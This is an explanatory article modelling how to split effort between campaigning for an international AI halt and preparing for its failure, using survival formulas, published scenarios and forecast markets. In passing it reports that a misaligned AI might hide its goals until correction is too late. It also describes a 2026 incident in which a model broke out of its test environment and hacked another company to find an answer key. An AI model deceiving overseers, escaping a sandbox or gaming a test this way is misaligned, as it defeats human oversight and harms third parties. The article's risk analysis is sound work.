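# Dividing effort between campaigning for an AI halt and preparing for its failure: the decision models

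## The choice between seeking a halt and preparing for none

Many people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think that its development, if it continues as it is, could end in catastrophe, and some think it probably will. They can respond in broadly two ways. They can press governments to stop the development of more capable systems everywhere, or they can assume that no such halt will come and work on making the outcome less bad without one. Time and money given to one cannot go to the other, so anyone who takes the danger seriously has to divide their resources, if only by default.

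Dividing effort between seeking a halt and preparing for none is a decision under uncertainty. Part of it can be calculated from the chance of a halt, the good a halt would do, and the difference one more year of work would make on either side. There seems to be no published model of exactly this division, so any formula for it is illustrative, as are the round numbers used in it. The estimates attributed to named people are ones they have published, and these differ widely.

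### The catastrophe

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses the best human experts at practically every mental task. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists four dangers on the way to superintelligence. AI systems might take control from humanity in pursuit of goals that people do not share, which would probably mean extinction. Malicious people might use AI to make biological weapons. Rivalry over AI might lead to war between the great powers. A stable worldwide dictatorship might make its values permanent. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon.

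Alignment is the task of giving an AI system the goals that people intend. Testing for bad goals and correcting them along the way may fail, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In a podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he explained that a capable system with the wrong goals might understand its situation and hide those goals until it no longer needed to, when it would be too late to correct them. His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which leaves little time either to seek a halt or to prepare for not getting one.

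Plenty of informed people reject the premise behind this choice. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee on an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like Lee, who do not. For people who share Lee's view, the question of how to divide effort hardly arises, because seeking a halt and preparing for none both respond to a danger that he doubts.

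### Halts, pacing and the work for each

A halt is an enforced international stop to the development of more capable frontier AI, lasting years or longer. Barnett and Scher's version would last until the field had justified confidence that progress could resume without catastrophic risk, which they say might take decades. A company or country stopping alone is not a halt in this sense, and whether to urge anyone to do so is a separate question.

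Pacing slows capability gains without stopping them. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports an example that Kokotajlo gave a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. He cited estimates that the leading laboratories spend around half of their computing power on AI research, and said that cutting this to something like 10 percent would slow the race considerably and free the machines for customers and safety work.

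Halt advocacy is work meant to make a halt more likely. It includes campaigning, lobbying, treaty drafting and verification research, which looks for ways one country can check that another is keeping an agreement. A simple example is gathering signatures for a public statement against the race to superintelligence.

A fallback plan is work meant to raise the odds of survival if AI development continues without a halt. It may consist of alignment research, preparations inside companies for handling systems that nobody fully trusts, or rules that leave a little more room for caution during a race. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, for example, sets out a plan for an imaginary "responsible AI developer" called Magma. Magma's only objective is to minimise risks on the scale of a takeover by AI or by people, even where that requires dangerous actions. *Planning for extreme AI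 risks* calls this "a dangerous plan for a dangerous world", a description that could apply to most fallback plans because they assume that the safer course has failed.

### The menu in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed published set of scenarios with and without a deal. It is a policy recommendation written as a year-by-year story. The story branches into five plans in 2029, when the US government has to decide what to do about an approaching superintelligence.

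Plan A, which the authors recommend, is a verified slowdown that the United States and China agree on. Hamamoto summarizes the sequence. In the first year, the two countries declare their AI chips and inspect each other's, and all new training stops while existing models keep running. Research resumes in 2030, in full public view. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that both countries then raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. They pause the increase in 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field. Researchers use those systems to work on alignment for the next several years, and cautious progress toward superintelligence resumes around 2040.

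The next three plans have no such deal. In Plan B the United States merges its leading laboratories into one project under the president and sabotages China's programme, hoping to use the longer lead for safety work. The authors have "complicated feelings" about it, mostly because of the risk of war. In Plan C the leading laboratory gives up some of its lead, a matter of months, to work on safety before continuing. Plan D is the race at nearly full speed, with at least 1 percent of resources going to safety, and the authors who gave estimates all think it is the most likely path. Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, estimated the time between AI that can automate programming and AI that could take over at about six years under Plan A, two or three under Plan B, and roughly one under C or D.

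Plan S is an indefinite halt. Governments track existing chips, forbid large training runs and ban research into better algorithms, while the public keeps the AI it already has. The AI Futures Project treats this as a serious proposal and wrote in a forum discussion that it might be better than Plan A. It still prefers Plan A because it expects a shutdown agreement to collapse within a decade or so. The race would then resume with less alignment research done, since researchers would have had only weak systems to study. Alexander points to arms control, where the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The project grants that Plan S is simpler, and so harder for well-meaning regulators to get wrong.

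Axios' *First look* (2026) described Plan A as a proposal to slow everything down, while Semafor's *View* described it as a temporary pause. Both are partly right. Plan A is a long period of pacing that includes a pause starting in 2035. That pause is long enough and well enough enforced to count as a halt, but it comes at a level of capability far above the one that a halt in 2029 would freeze.

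Lifland estimated the chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plans A to D but not Plan S, so the scenario has no survival estimate for a strict halt. The estimate for Plan A is the closest substitute, but only a rough one. It includes the danger of advancing AI from 2030 to 2035, which a strict halt would avoid, so it may be too low. It also assumes help with alignment from expert-level AI, which a strict halt would forgo, so it may be too high. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

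Plan A could also turn into something like Plan S, because it allows its pause to continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom thezvi quotes, doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks that attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut everything down.

### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher had set out their own scenarios a year earlier. In the one they favour, governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping AI development on demand, and later use it to halt development. They also describe three alternatives. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over its development everywhere. Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement of private companies under little regulation. Under Threat of Sabotage, development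 stays slow because each country knows that its rivals would sabotage a project that got too far ahead.

Barnett and Scher rate how much of each danger the scenarios carry:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

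These are the judgements of two people at an organisation that argues for a halt, so they should carry only limited weight. Even so, Barnett and Scher call their favoured scenario difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy", and they give it a moderate risk of locking in something bad.

The two lists of options overlap only in part. Light-Touch is close to Plan D, the National Project shares its central features with Plan B, and the Halt resembles Plan S. Nothing in the MIRI list quite corresponds to Plan A's steady advance under joint supervision. The MIRI report also distinguishes building the switch, meaning the capacity to halt, from deciding to use it. A government can build the switch while it still doubts that it will ever want to halt, and someone who thinks a halt is unlikely in the next few years may still think the switch is worth having.

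### What there is to divide

Effort means any scarce resource that a person or organisation can devote to one kind of work or the other, but not both at once. It is conveniently measured in years of skilled work and the money that pays for them. MIRI, for example, began with technical research on alignment and shifted its effort towards policy and public communication from mid-2023. Skilled people are in short supply on any view. Barnett and Scher list about 400 open questions in AI governance and expect to make progress on only a small subset.

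The current split of funding is less clear. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses "Plan 1" for seeking an international stop and "Plan 2" for making superintelligence go well despite a race. It argues that Plan 2 receives so much more funding that even donors who place more hope in Plan 2 would do more good by giving to Plan 1. The essay offers no figures for this, but the form of its reasoning is sound. Donors need to know the effect of their next contribution, which can be large in a neglected field even if the field's prospects are modest.

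Political credit and attention are harder to count. An organisation that asks a legislator for a worldwide halt may find the legislator less receptive when it later proposes a modest rule about safety testing, and *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes researchers who are reluctant to back a halt in public. thezvi observes that most people will never read Plan A and will reduce it to a few sentences. A campaign that gets only a few sentences has little room to both demand a halt and explain what companies should do without one.

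Some work is useful whether or not a halt happens. Kokotajlo advises people with hardware skills to build verification devices, and suggests that people in policy press for chip tracking, whistleblower protection and more AI expertise in government. A government that knows where the chips are can enforce a halt, but it can also enforce export controls or notice a reckless project in the middle of a race. Barnett and Scher similarly think the Off Switch would help against terrorism and international instability even if worries about alignment proved unfounded. Verification research is meant to support a halt, but it also has value if no halt happens, and a fair calculation has to count both benefits.

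### Expected value

The usual tool for comparing uncertain prospects is expected value. One multiplies the worth of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Suppose that a rescue service can afford only one of two missions:

- Mission 1 has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people: 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 expected lives.
- Mission 2 has a 60% chance of saving 150 people: 0.60 × 150 = 90 expected lives.

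Mission 1 has the higher expected value, although it fails nine times in ten. So the low chance of a halt does not by itself show that working for one is a waste. But a large benefit from success is not enough to justify the attempt either. If Mission 1 had an 8 percent chance of success, its expected value would drop to 80 lives and the service should choose the other mission.

The simplest scoring gives survival a value of 1 and AI catastrophe a value of 0. Expected value then equals the probability of survival, and a year of work is worth the percentage points it adds to that probability, whether it makes a halt more likely or makes the lack of one less deadly. This scoring is crude because it treats all outcomes without a catastrophe as equally good. For each of Plans A to D, Lifland estimated the probability of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and the probability of reaching a great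 future, and the second is much lower in every case. Someone who cares mainly about the great future would have to give a separate score to outcomes that avoid a takeover but fall short of that future.

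## The basic formula for survival with and without a halt

Let V stand for the overall chance that humanity avoids an AI catastrophe. Humanity can reach survival by two routes: either a halt happens and people come through it safely, or no halt happens and they come through anyway. Three probabilities are enough to calculate V:

- Halt odds (p): the probability that governments adopt a halt in time and that it holds.
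- Halt survival (H): the probability of avoiding catastrophe given a halt.
- Fallback survival (F): the probability of avoiding catastrophe given that no halt happens.

A halt happens with probability p, and survival then follows with probability H, so the halt route contributes pH. The route without a halt has probability 1 − p and contributes (1 − p)F. The two routes exclude each other, so their contributions add up:

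V = pH + (1 − p)F

This equation follows from the definitions, so people who accept them can disagree only about the three inputs and how far effort can change them.

Both survival figures are conditional. F is the chance of survival in a world where no halt has come, and such a world may be unusual. Perhaps the great powers trust each other less there, which would make a race more dangerous, or perhaps no halt came because AI systems had given little cause for alarm, which would make survival likelier. H has to cover the years after the halt as well as the halt itself. Barnett and Scher would let narrow AI systems for biology and medicine continue during a halt and would widen the list of permitted work as understanding improved. An estimate of H must therefore include the risk that governments permit something dangerous or lift the halt too soon.

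### A published relative of the formula

The closest published model, from *AI Survival Stories* by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, has four layers of protection. Scientific barriers may keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. If they do not, humanity may ban the research. Without a ban, the AI systems' goals may still keep them from destroying humanity. If those goals are bad, people may be able to detect and disable the systems. Destruction requires every layer to fail, so its probability is the product of the four failure probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers failed. If each of these probabilities is 50 percent, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent.

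The ban in this model corresponds to a halt, and the layers of alignment and oversight together make up F. Cappelen and his co-authors have in mind a ban that protects humanity for thousands of years, so a successful ban simply is survival. Setting H = 1 (and leaving aside the chance that the science stalls) turns the formula for V into the same kind of product:

1 − V = (1 − p)(1 − F)

A halt that lasts for years or decades and then ends is weaker than a permanent ban. Even if it succeeds, people may still have to face the danger later, so the fuller formula has to include H.

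### What one more point is worth

Suppose a campaign raises the probability of a halt by one percentage point and changes nothing else. Survival has probability H with a halt and F without one, so the overall probability of survival rises by H − F percentage points. The difference H − F is the survival gap.

Suppose instead that fallback work raises F by one point. The improvement matters only if no halt happens, so overall survival rises by 1 − p of a point. In the notation of calculus these two results are the partial derivatives of V:

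∂V/∂p = H − F

∂V/∂F = 1 − p

Now let a year of work add a points to p if it goes to halt advocacy, or b points to F if it goes to a fallback plan. Advocacy is the better use of the year when a(H − F) is greater than b(1 − p), which is the same as saying:

a/b > (1 − p)/(H − F)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. For each point that a year of work could have added to fallback survival, advocacy must add more than this many points to the odds of a halt to be the better use of that year. The ratio doesn't measure how hard either gain is to achieve. If H is no higher than F, there is no break-even ratio, because a halt would then leave the odds of survival unchanged or lower them.

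The derivative ∂V/∂H = p applies to work that helps only after a halt has begun, such as plans for how to use the extra time. When a halt is unlikely, each point this work adds to H raises V only slightly. Much alignment research would help with or without a halt, however, and research that raises both H and F by one point raises V by one point, whatever p is.

These values are exact if only one input changes. If p and F rise together, adding the separate gains overstates the total by the product of the two increases, because the improvement in F makes no difference in worlds that now have a halt. This overstatement is tiny for one person's work. If each input rises by a tenth of a percentage point, it is one ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

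### A base case

The round numbers p = 0.10, H = 0.85 and F = 0.40 make the formula easier to use and are close to some well-known forecasters' estimates. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2040* gives Plan A "or something like it" a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, which puts H at about 0.85. He also thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions, so his F should be below 0.50.

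Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, is a little more hopeful about F. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports his view that pressing ahead as fast as possible carries a 50 percent chance of disaster. (Mowshowitz is the blogger who writes as thezvi.)

None of these people was estimating the inputs to this formula, and their estimates match those inputs only loosely. The 15 percent applies to Plan A, which is only a rough stand-in for a strict halt. "No halt" covers more than racing at full speed. It also includes a leading laboratory giving up some of its lead for safety, which raises F. War, misuse and dictatorship lower F, because avoiding loss of control is only part of avoiding catastrophe.

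With the round numbers, the calculation is:

V = 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.085 + 0.36 = 0.445

Overall survival is a little less likely than not. This is consistent with Kokotajlo's remark that, all things considered, he does not expect people to solve the alignment problem in time. Raising the odds of a halt by one percentage point raises overall survival by 0.45 points, while raising fallback survival by one point raises it by 0.90 points. The break-even ratio is 0.90/0.45 = 2.

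A researcher who could raise F by a tenth of a point with a year of alignment work would have to raise the halt odds by more than two tenths of a point to do better as a campaigner. The ratio shows which effects the researcher needs to compare, but whether anyone can achieve either is an empirical question.

### How the answer moves with F and with p

The break-even ratio is very sensitive to the prospects without a halt. Someone who gives humanity a 5 percent chance of surviving a race has a survival gap of 0.80 and a ratio of 0.90/0.80, or about 1.1, so a point of halt odds is worth nearly as much as a point of fallback survival. If that chance is 80 percent, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and the ratio rises to 18. Christiano's estimate of 50 percent gives a ratio of about 2.6. Someone who believes that companies will probably manage would therefore need a campaign to raise the odds of a halt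 much more before joining it than someone who believes that they will almost certainly fail.

The probability of a halt, p, matters little by comparison. With H and F at their base values, the ratio is about 2.2 when p = 0.02 and about 1.8 when p = 0.20, so a tenfold disagreement about p changes the ratio by less than a quarter. The change is small because p enters the ratio only through 1 − p, the chance that fallback work is needed, which falls only from 98 to 80 percent.

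This result is surprising because sceptics of a halt usually give its low probability as their reason for working on something else. In the formula, a low probability is a weak reason by itself, but a strong one if it also means that a year of campaigning adds fewer points, as people who give a halt a 2 percent chance usually believe. Their disagreement with campaigners is then about a, the points that a year of campaigning adds, and they should argue about a directly.

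Two of the imaginary forecasters in *AI Survival Stories* show the same pattern. An "alignment fan" gives a ban a 20 percent chance, alignment 50 percent and oversight 40 percent, each on the assumption that earlier layers have failed. Alignment and oversight both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so F = 0.70. A "cultural plateau fan", who puts more hope in a ban, gives the ban 30 percent, alignment 20 percent and oversight 10 percent, which makes F = 0.28. Cappelen and colleagues use the figures only to calculate the chance of destruction, but they can also go into the break-even ratio with H = 1. The alignment fan's ratio comes out at about 2.7 and the plateau fan's at slightly under 1. If the alignment fan adopted the other's view of the ban and nothing else, the ratio would fall only to 2.3. Nearly all of the difference comes from what they expect to happen without a ban. (Both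 also allow for the science stalling, but that possibility scales down the value of both kinds of work equally and cancels out.)

Many people are unsure of F, and they can easily make a mistake in averaging. The correct method is to average the value of each kind of work across the possible cases and then divide, rather than to average the break-even ratios. For example, someone might think alignment is equally likely to be very hard, with F = 0.05, or fairly easy, with F = 0.75. The survival gap is 0.80 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, which averages to 0.45, the same as in the base case, so the break-even ratio is 2. Averaging the ratios for the two cases, about 1.1 and 9, would wrongly give about 5.

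### When effort shifts log-odds

So far, nothing links a and b to the current levels of p and F. The linear version of the model makes the simplest assumption, that a and b are constant, so a year of work adds the same number of points whatever the current level. This cannot hold everywhere, since enough years of work would push a probability above 100 percent.

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg recommend thinking in proportions instead. They treat the probability of human extinction from a given risk as the product of three factors: the chance that a catastrophe starts, the chance that it then becomes global, and the chance that it then kills everyone. Halving any factor halves the product, so they advise asking how many times each factor can be halved. They warn that a factor close to 100 percent may be much harder to halve than a smaller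 one.

In the base case, the probability of no halt is 90 percent. Halving it means raising the chance of a halt from 10 to 55 percent, which would be a political revolution. Halving the 60 percent chance of failure without a halt means raising F, the chance of survival without a halt, from 40 to 70 percent, which is also an enormous task but a smaller one. The two changes would be equally valuable if a halt guaranteed survival. With H, the chance of survival after a halt, at 0.85, halving the chance of no halt cuts the overall risk from 55.5 to about 35 percent, while halving the chance of failure without a halt cuts it to 28.5 percent.

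Log-odds express the idea that extreme probabilities are hard to move. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 10 percent chance has odds of 1 to 9. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

L(x) = ln(x/(1 − x))

Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50 percent, negative below it and positive above it. They have no upper or lower limit, so effort can keep adding to them without raising the probability above 100 percent. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.105. This raises a probability of 2 percent to about 2.2 percent, 10 percent to 10.9 percent, and 40 percent to 42.4 percent. The same addition therefore gains about 0.2 percentage points in the first case and 2.4 in the last.

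Suppose that a unit of advocacy adds k to the log-odds of a halt and a unit of fallback work adds m to the log-odds of surviving without one. A small increase in the log-odds of x raises x itself at the rate x(1 − x). Advocacy therefore adds kp(1 − p) to the halt odds, and fallback work adds mF(1 − F) to fallback survival. Multiplying each by the worth of a point gives their marginal values:

Advocacy: kp(1 − p)(H − F)

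Fallback: mF(1 − F)(1 − p)

The factor 1 − p appears in both and cancels when one divides the value of advocacy by the value of fallback work:

kp(H − F)/(mF(1 − F))

The relative value of advocacy is now proportional to p, so doubling the chance of a halt doubles it, and people whose estimates of p differ tenfold will also differ tenfold on how valuable advocacy is relative to fallback work. In the base case, with k and m equal, the quotient is 0.045/0.24, or about 0.19. Fallback work is then more than five times as valuable as advocacy, and k has to be 5.3 times m for the two to break even.

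The table compares the two versions, with H fixed at 0.85. The linear column shows how many points advocacy must add to p for each point fallback work adds to F. The log-odds column shows how many times stronger advocacy must be than fallback work, measured as k/m.

| Halt odds (p) | Fallback survival (F) | Break-even, linear | Break-even, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
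| 0.10 | 0.80 | 18 | 32 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 2.2 | 27 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Deep pessimism about the fallback favours advocacy even more strongly in the log-odds version. At F = 0.05, advocacy is the better choice even if its push is somewhat weaker than preparation's, because the survival gap is wide and a 5 percent chance is hard to raise.

Using log-odds also changes the result for someone torn between F = 0.05 and F = 0.75. In the linear version, that person could use the average, 0.40, and get the right answer. If effort shifts log-odds, fallback work achieves less at either value than it would if F were 0.40, because both are further from 0.5. The break-even strength falls from 5.3 to about 2.6. Someone who thinks alignment is either nearly hopeless or fairly easy therefore has more reason to campaign than someone who is sure that F is 0.40, even though both give the same overall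 odds.

Which version is more realistic depends on the kind of work. The case for log-odds is clearest where success means passing an unknown threshold. For example, alignment might work once research reaches a certain quality. If uncertainty about the gap between the current and required quality follows a logistic distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, each equal improvement in quality adds the same amount to the log-odds of success. An optimist and a pessimist can then agree on how much a piece of research helped while disagreeing about how much more improvement is needed.

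Some political work fits the linear version better. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that leaders will want a halt and lack only a way to check on each other. A working verification system then adds one percentage point to the chance of a halt, whether that chance was 2 percent or 20 percent before. Neither version adequately models diminishing returns, and nobody has measured k or m.

### Where survival comes from and where effort should go

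In the base case, the route without a halt contributes 0.36 of the total survival probability of 0.445, or 81 percent. If humanity survives, it will therefore most likely do so without a halt. This does not necessarily mean that most effort should go to fallback plans.

Scott Alexander uses a similar idea in *Against SURA*, a post criticising people who urge companies, employees and countries to stop whether or not their rivals do. He calls all attempts at a global pause "Plan A" and everything else "Plan C". According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander argues that a global pause is the best outcome and people should try for it, but that it probably will not happen and a large share of the successful outcomes come from Plan C. He therefore concludes that people should support a pause while preparing as well as possible for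 not getting one.

Mowshowitz accepts the claim about victories and calls it Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts the strategy for the world as a whole, but he does not think it is obviously right for a particular person or group, or "on the margin".

The formula supports him on the margin. The 81 percent is the average share of survival that comes from the no-halt route, given the work people are already expected to do. A person choosing a job needs the marginal value, which is the change that one more year of work would make. Suppose again that a year of fallback work adds a tenth of a point to F and so 0.09 of a point to V. The better choice then depends on how much a year of advocacy adds to p, even though the no-halt route supplies 81 percent of survival either way. If advocacy adds three tenths of a point to p, it is worth 0.135 and the person should campaign. If it adds one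 tenth, it is worth 0.045 and the person should do fallback work.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors similarly point out that the most concerning risk is not necessarily the most valuable one to act on. Cappelen and his co-authors also say that the best strategy depends on both how likely each way of surviving is and how much people can change that likelihood.

The share still provides some evidence about where effort should go. In the base case the halt route contributes 0.085 and the other route 0.36, a ratio of about 0.24. The marginal ratio in the log-odds version, with k and m equal, was about 0.19. This similarity is not a coincidence. If a halt guaranteed survival, the two ratios would differ only by the factor 1 − p, which is near 1 when a halt is unlikely. Using the share to decide where effort should go is therefore roughly right if a year of work shifts the log-odds equally on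 either side. That may be a reasonable assumption for someone who knows nothing about either kind of work, but it is a poor one for someone who knows, for example, that one side has far more money and people than the other.

### Outcomes that are neither a halt nor a race

The definition of p covers only a halt that governments adopt in time and that holds. Partial slowdowns, late halts and halts that collapse all count as "no halt", so F has to be an average over them. This doesn't make the formula wrong, but it can hide some of the effects of advocacy.

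The formula also works with more than two outcomes. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and survival chance Sᵢ, then the overall chance of survival, V, is the sum of the products pᵢSᵢ. Moving one percentage point of probability from outcome j to outcome i changes V by Sᵢ − Sⱼ percentage points. When the only outcomes are a halt and no halt, this difference is the survival gap.

How much the outcomes can differ is clear from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models pauses of several kinds. Its results depend on how long the takeoff, the period of very rapid AI progress, would last at full speed:

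| Kind of pause | Catastrophe, 18-month takeoff | Catastrophe, 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual, 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Mutual, 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Leader alone, best timing | 29% | 49% |

In a model with assumed hazards, the leader can pause alone for only about 12 months before its rival overtakes it. H for a mutual pause ranges from about 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the length of the pause and of the takeoff, so a single value for "a halt" covers a lot of variation. These model outputs should not be mixed with Kokotajlo's or Christiano's estimates.

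A pause by the leader alone may be much better than a race, though it does not count as a halt here. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional version, in which a company stops its frontier training, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes if others do not follow. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.55 with such a pause and 0.40 in a full race. A campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from the race to the conditional pause would then add 0.15 percentage points to the chance of survival. The two-outcome formula would miss this gain unless we raised F, the chance of fallback survival, to include it. An effect of advocacy on F is called a cross-effect.

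The effect of a halt also depends on when it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates the effect of a 12-month pause for different starting months, against a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and does so even for a case in which safety research achieves nothing. A halt that begins after dangerous systems exist has to contain those systems as well as prevent new ones. If this reduced H from 0.85 to 0.65, the survival gap would fall from 0.45 to 0.25 and the linear break-even ratio would rise from 2 to 3.6. Delay also has an advantage because later systems may be able to help with alignment, which is why Plan A pauses so late.

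A halt that collapses could leave survival less likely than no halt at all. Kokotajlo warns that computing power would keep accumulating during an agreement, so a race that resumed after a breakdown might have 10 or even 100 times as much and run correspondingly faster. Suppose that governments have a 20 percent chance of signing a halt and that half of signed halts last, which keeps p at 0.10. Suppose also that the chance of survival is 0.40 if they never sign and only 0.30 if they sign and the halt collapses. To raise the chance of a lasting halt by one percentage point, campaigners must then raise the chance of a signed halt by two points, which also raises the chance of a collapsed halt by one. The first increase adds 0.45 of a point to the chance of survival and the second subtracts 0.10, so the total gain is 0.35 of a point instead of 0.45.

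The effect can also go the other way. If people used the time before the collapse well, the chance of survival after it might be 0.50, and the gain would be 0.55. If the deal breaks down, Plan A calls for destroying the data centres built since it began, so that the race would resume with roughly the computing power it had before. Either the rival would control kill switches for these data centres, or they would be sited in third countries, where an attack need not start a world war.

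## The odds of a halt and how far advocacy moves them

People arguing about whether to campaign for a halt often confuse the probability of a halt, *p*, with *a*, the number of percentage points that a year of campaigning would add to it. Either can be large while the other is small. If a frightening accident would make governments stop AI development whatever campaigners did, *p* could be high even though *a* was close to zero. If leaders already wanted a halt and lacked only the equipment to inspect each other's data centres, *p* could be low, but *a* could be large, at least for the engineers who could build that equipment.

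Nearly all the published numbers are estimates of p, although a matters more in the linear version of the formula.

### What forecasters estimate

The base case took p = 0.10 from the 5 to 20 percent that *AI 2040* gives for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo's own estimate has moved within that range. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, to look for the test's answer key. By the time he recorded a Lawfare podcast on 3 August, Kokotajlo had raised Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut Plan D, the race at maximum speed, from 30 to 20. The other seven points must have gone to other outcomes, such as the United States slowing down a little on its own.

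The forecast closest to the definition of a halt is Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, a market in which people bet play money. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do a wide range of tasks.) In March 2026 its price implied a 23 percent chance of a moratorium before 2034. The moratorium must be binding, with real enforcement such as inspections or chip controls. Either the United States, China, the European Union and Britain must all adopt it, or a smaller coalition must adopt it and commit to stopping everyone else. The rules set no minimum duration, so a moratorium that collapsed after six months would count. One that came after dangerous systems already existed would also count. Very few people have traded in this market, so its price deserves little weight.

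More people have forecast a less demanding event on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* covers any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. A treaty that only required the two countries to report their largest training runs would seem to qualify. In October 2024 the forecast was 20 percent by 2030, 30 percent by 2035 and 37 percent by 2040. By August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, the forecasts for 2030 and 2035 had fallen to 16 and 25 percent. Interpolating between these gives about 21 percent for 2033, slightly less than Manifold's figure for a much more demanding event. Some of the discrepancy exists because a moratorium without China's consent would count on Manifold, but more of it is probably because the Manifold market is thinly traded.

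Other forecasts concern steps well short of a halt. Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) covers a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and stood at 50 percent in December 2024. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21 percent in July 2026. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* stood at 13 percent in June. OpenAI has since paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security. That pause appears to fit the market's wording, but it did not by itself bring a halt closer.

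| Source | Event | Probability | Is the event a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* | Plan A or something like it | 5–20% | Roughly, though the long pause comes late |
| Manifold | Enforced moratorium before 2034 | 23% | Yes, if it comes in time and lasts |
| Metaculus | US–China treaty that controls or monitors AI, by 2035 | 25% | No, monitoring is enough |
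| Metaculus | International AI agency before 2030 | 50% | No |
| Metaculus | US safety statute or order in 2026 | 21% | No |
| Solflare | A leading company pauses before 2027 | 13% | No |

Calculating p from a forecast of adoption also requires estimates of how likely a moratorium is to come in time and, if it does, to hold. Suppose that governments have a 20 percent chance of adopting a moratorium, that 70 percent of such moratoria would come in time, and that 70 percent of those would hold. Then p = 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.70, or about 10 percent, so using the chance of adoption as the odds of a halt would roughly double the estimate.

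### Why the odds may be low

Jeremie and Edouard Harris are physicists who founded Gladstone AI and wrote the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk that the US government commissioned. They have interviewed leading arms control negotiators and concluded that a US–China AI treaty will not happen if things go on as they are. In an interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" because ratifying it would take a two-thirds majority in the Senate. He also said that the United States does not yet have the technology to verify with confidence that China had stopped.

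A halt doesn't have to be a treaty, which would face an obstacle in the Senate. Manifold's rules would accept coordinated national policies, and Kokotajlo doesn't picture a signing ceremony either. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, he compares Plan A to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs were constantly in touch even though the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project. He imagines hundreds of officials in each government talking to each other all the time. Governments would be more likely to adopt an arrangement like that because it needs no Senate vote, but it would be less likely to last because the next president could drop it more easily than a treaty. This happened to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which never went to the Senate as a treaty.

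The disagreement about verification is smaller than it sounds. Kokotajlo argues that verification is feasible because, by his estimate, about 99 percent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that verification would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, adds in Persuasion that one Taiwanese company makes almost all the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch supplier, and that data centres are visible to satellites. This evidence supports the view that someone could build a verification system. Harris argues that nobody has built one yet, and a government deciding next year would have to go by what exists. Miotti also warns that better algorithms and smaller hardware could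 make monitoring impossible within a few years, so p may fall if the work takes too long.

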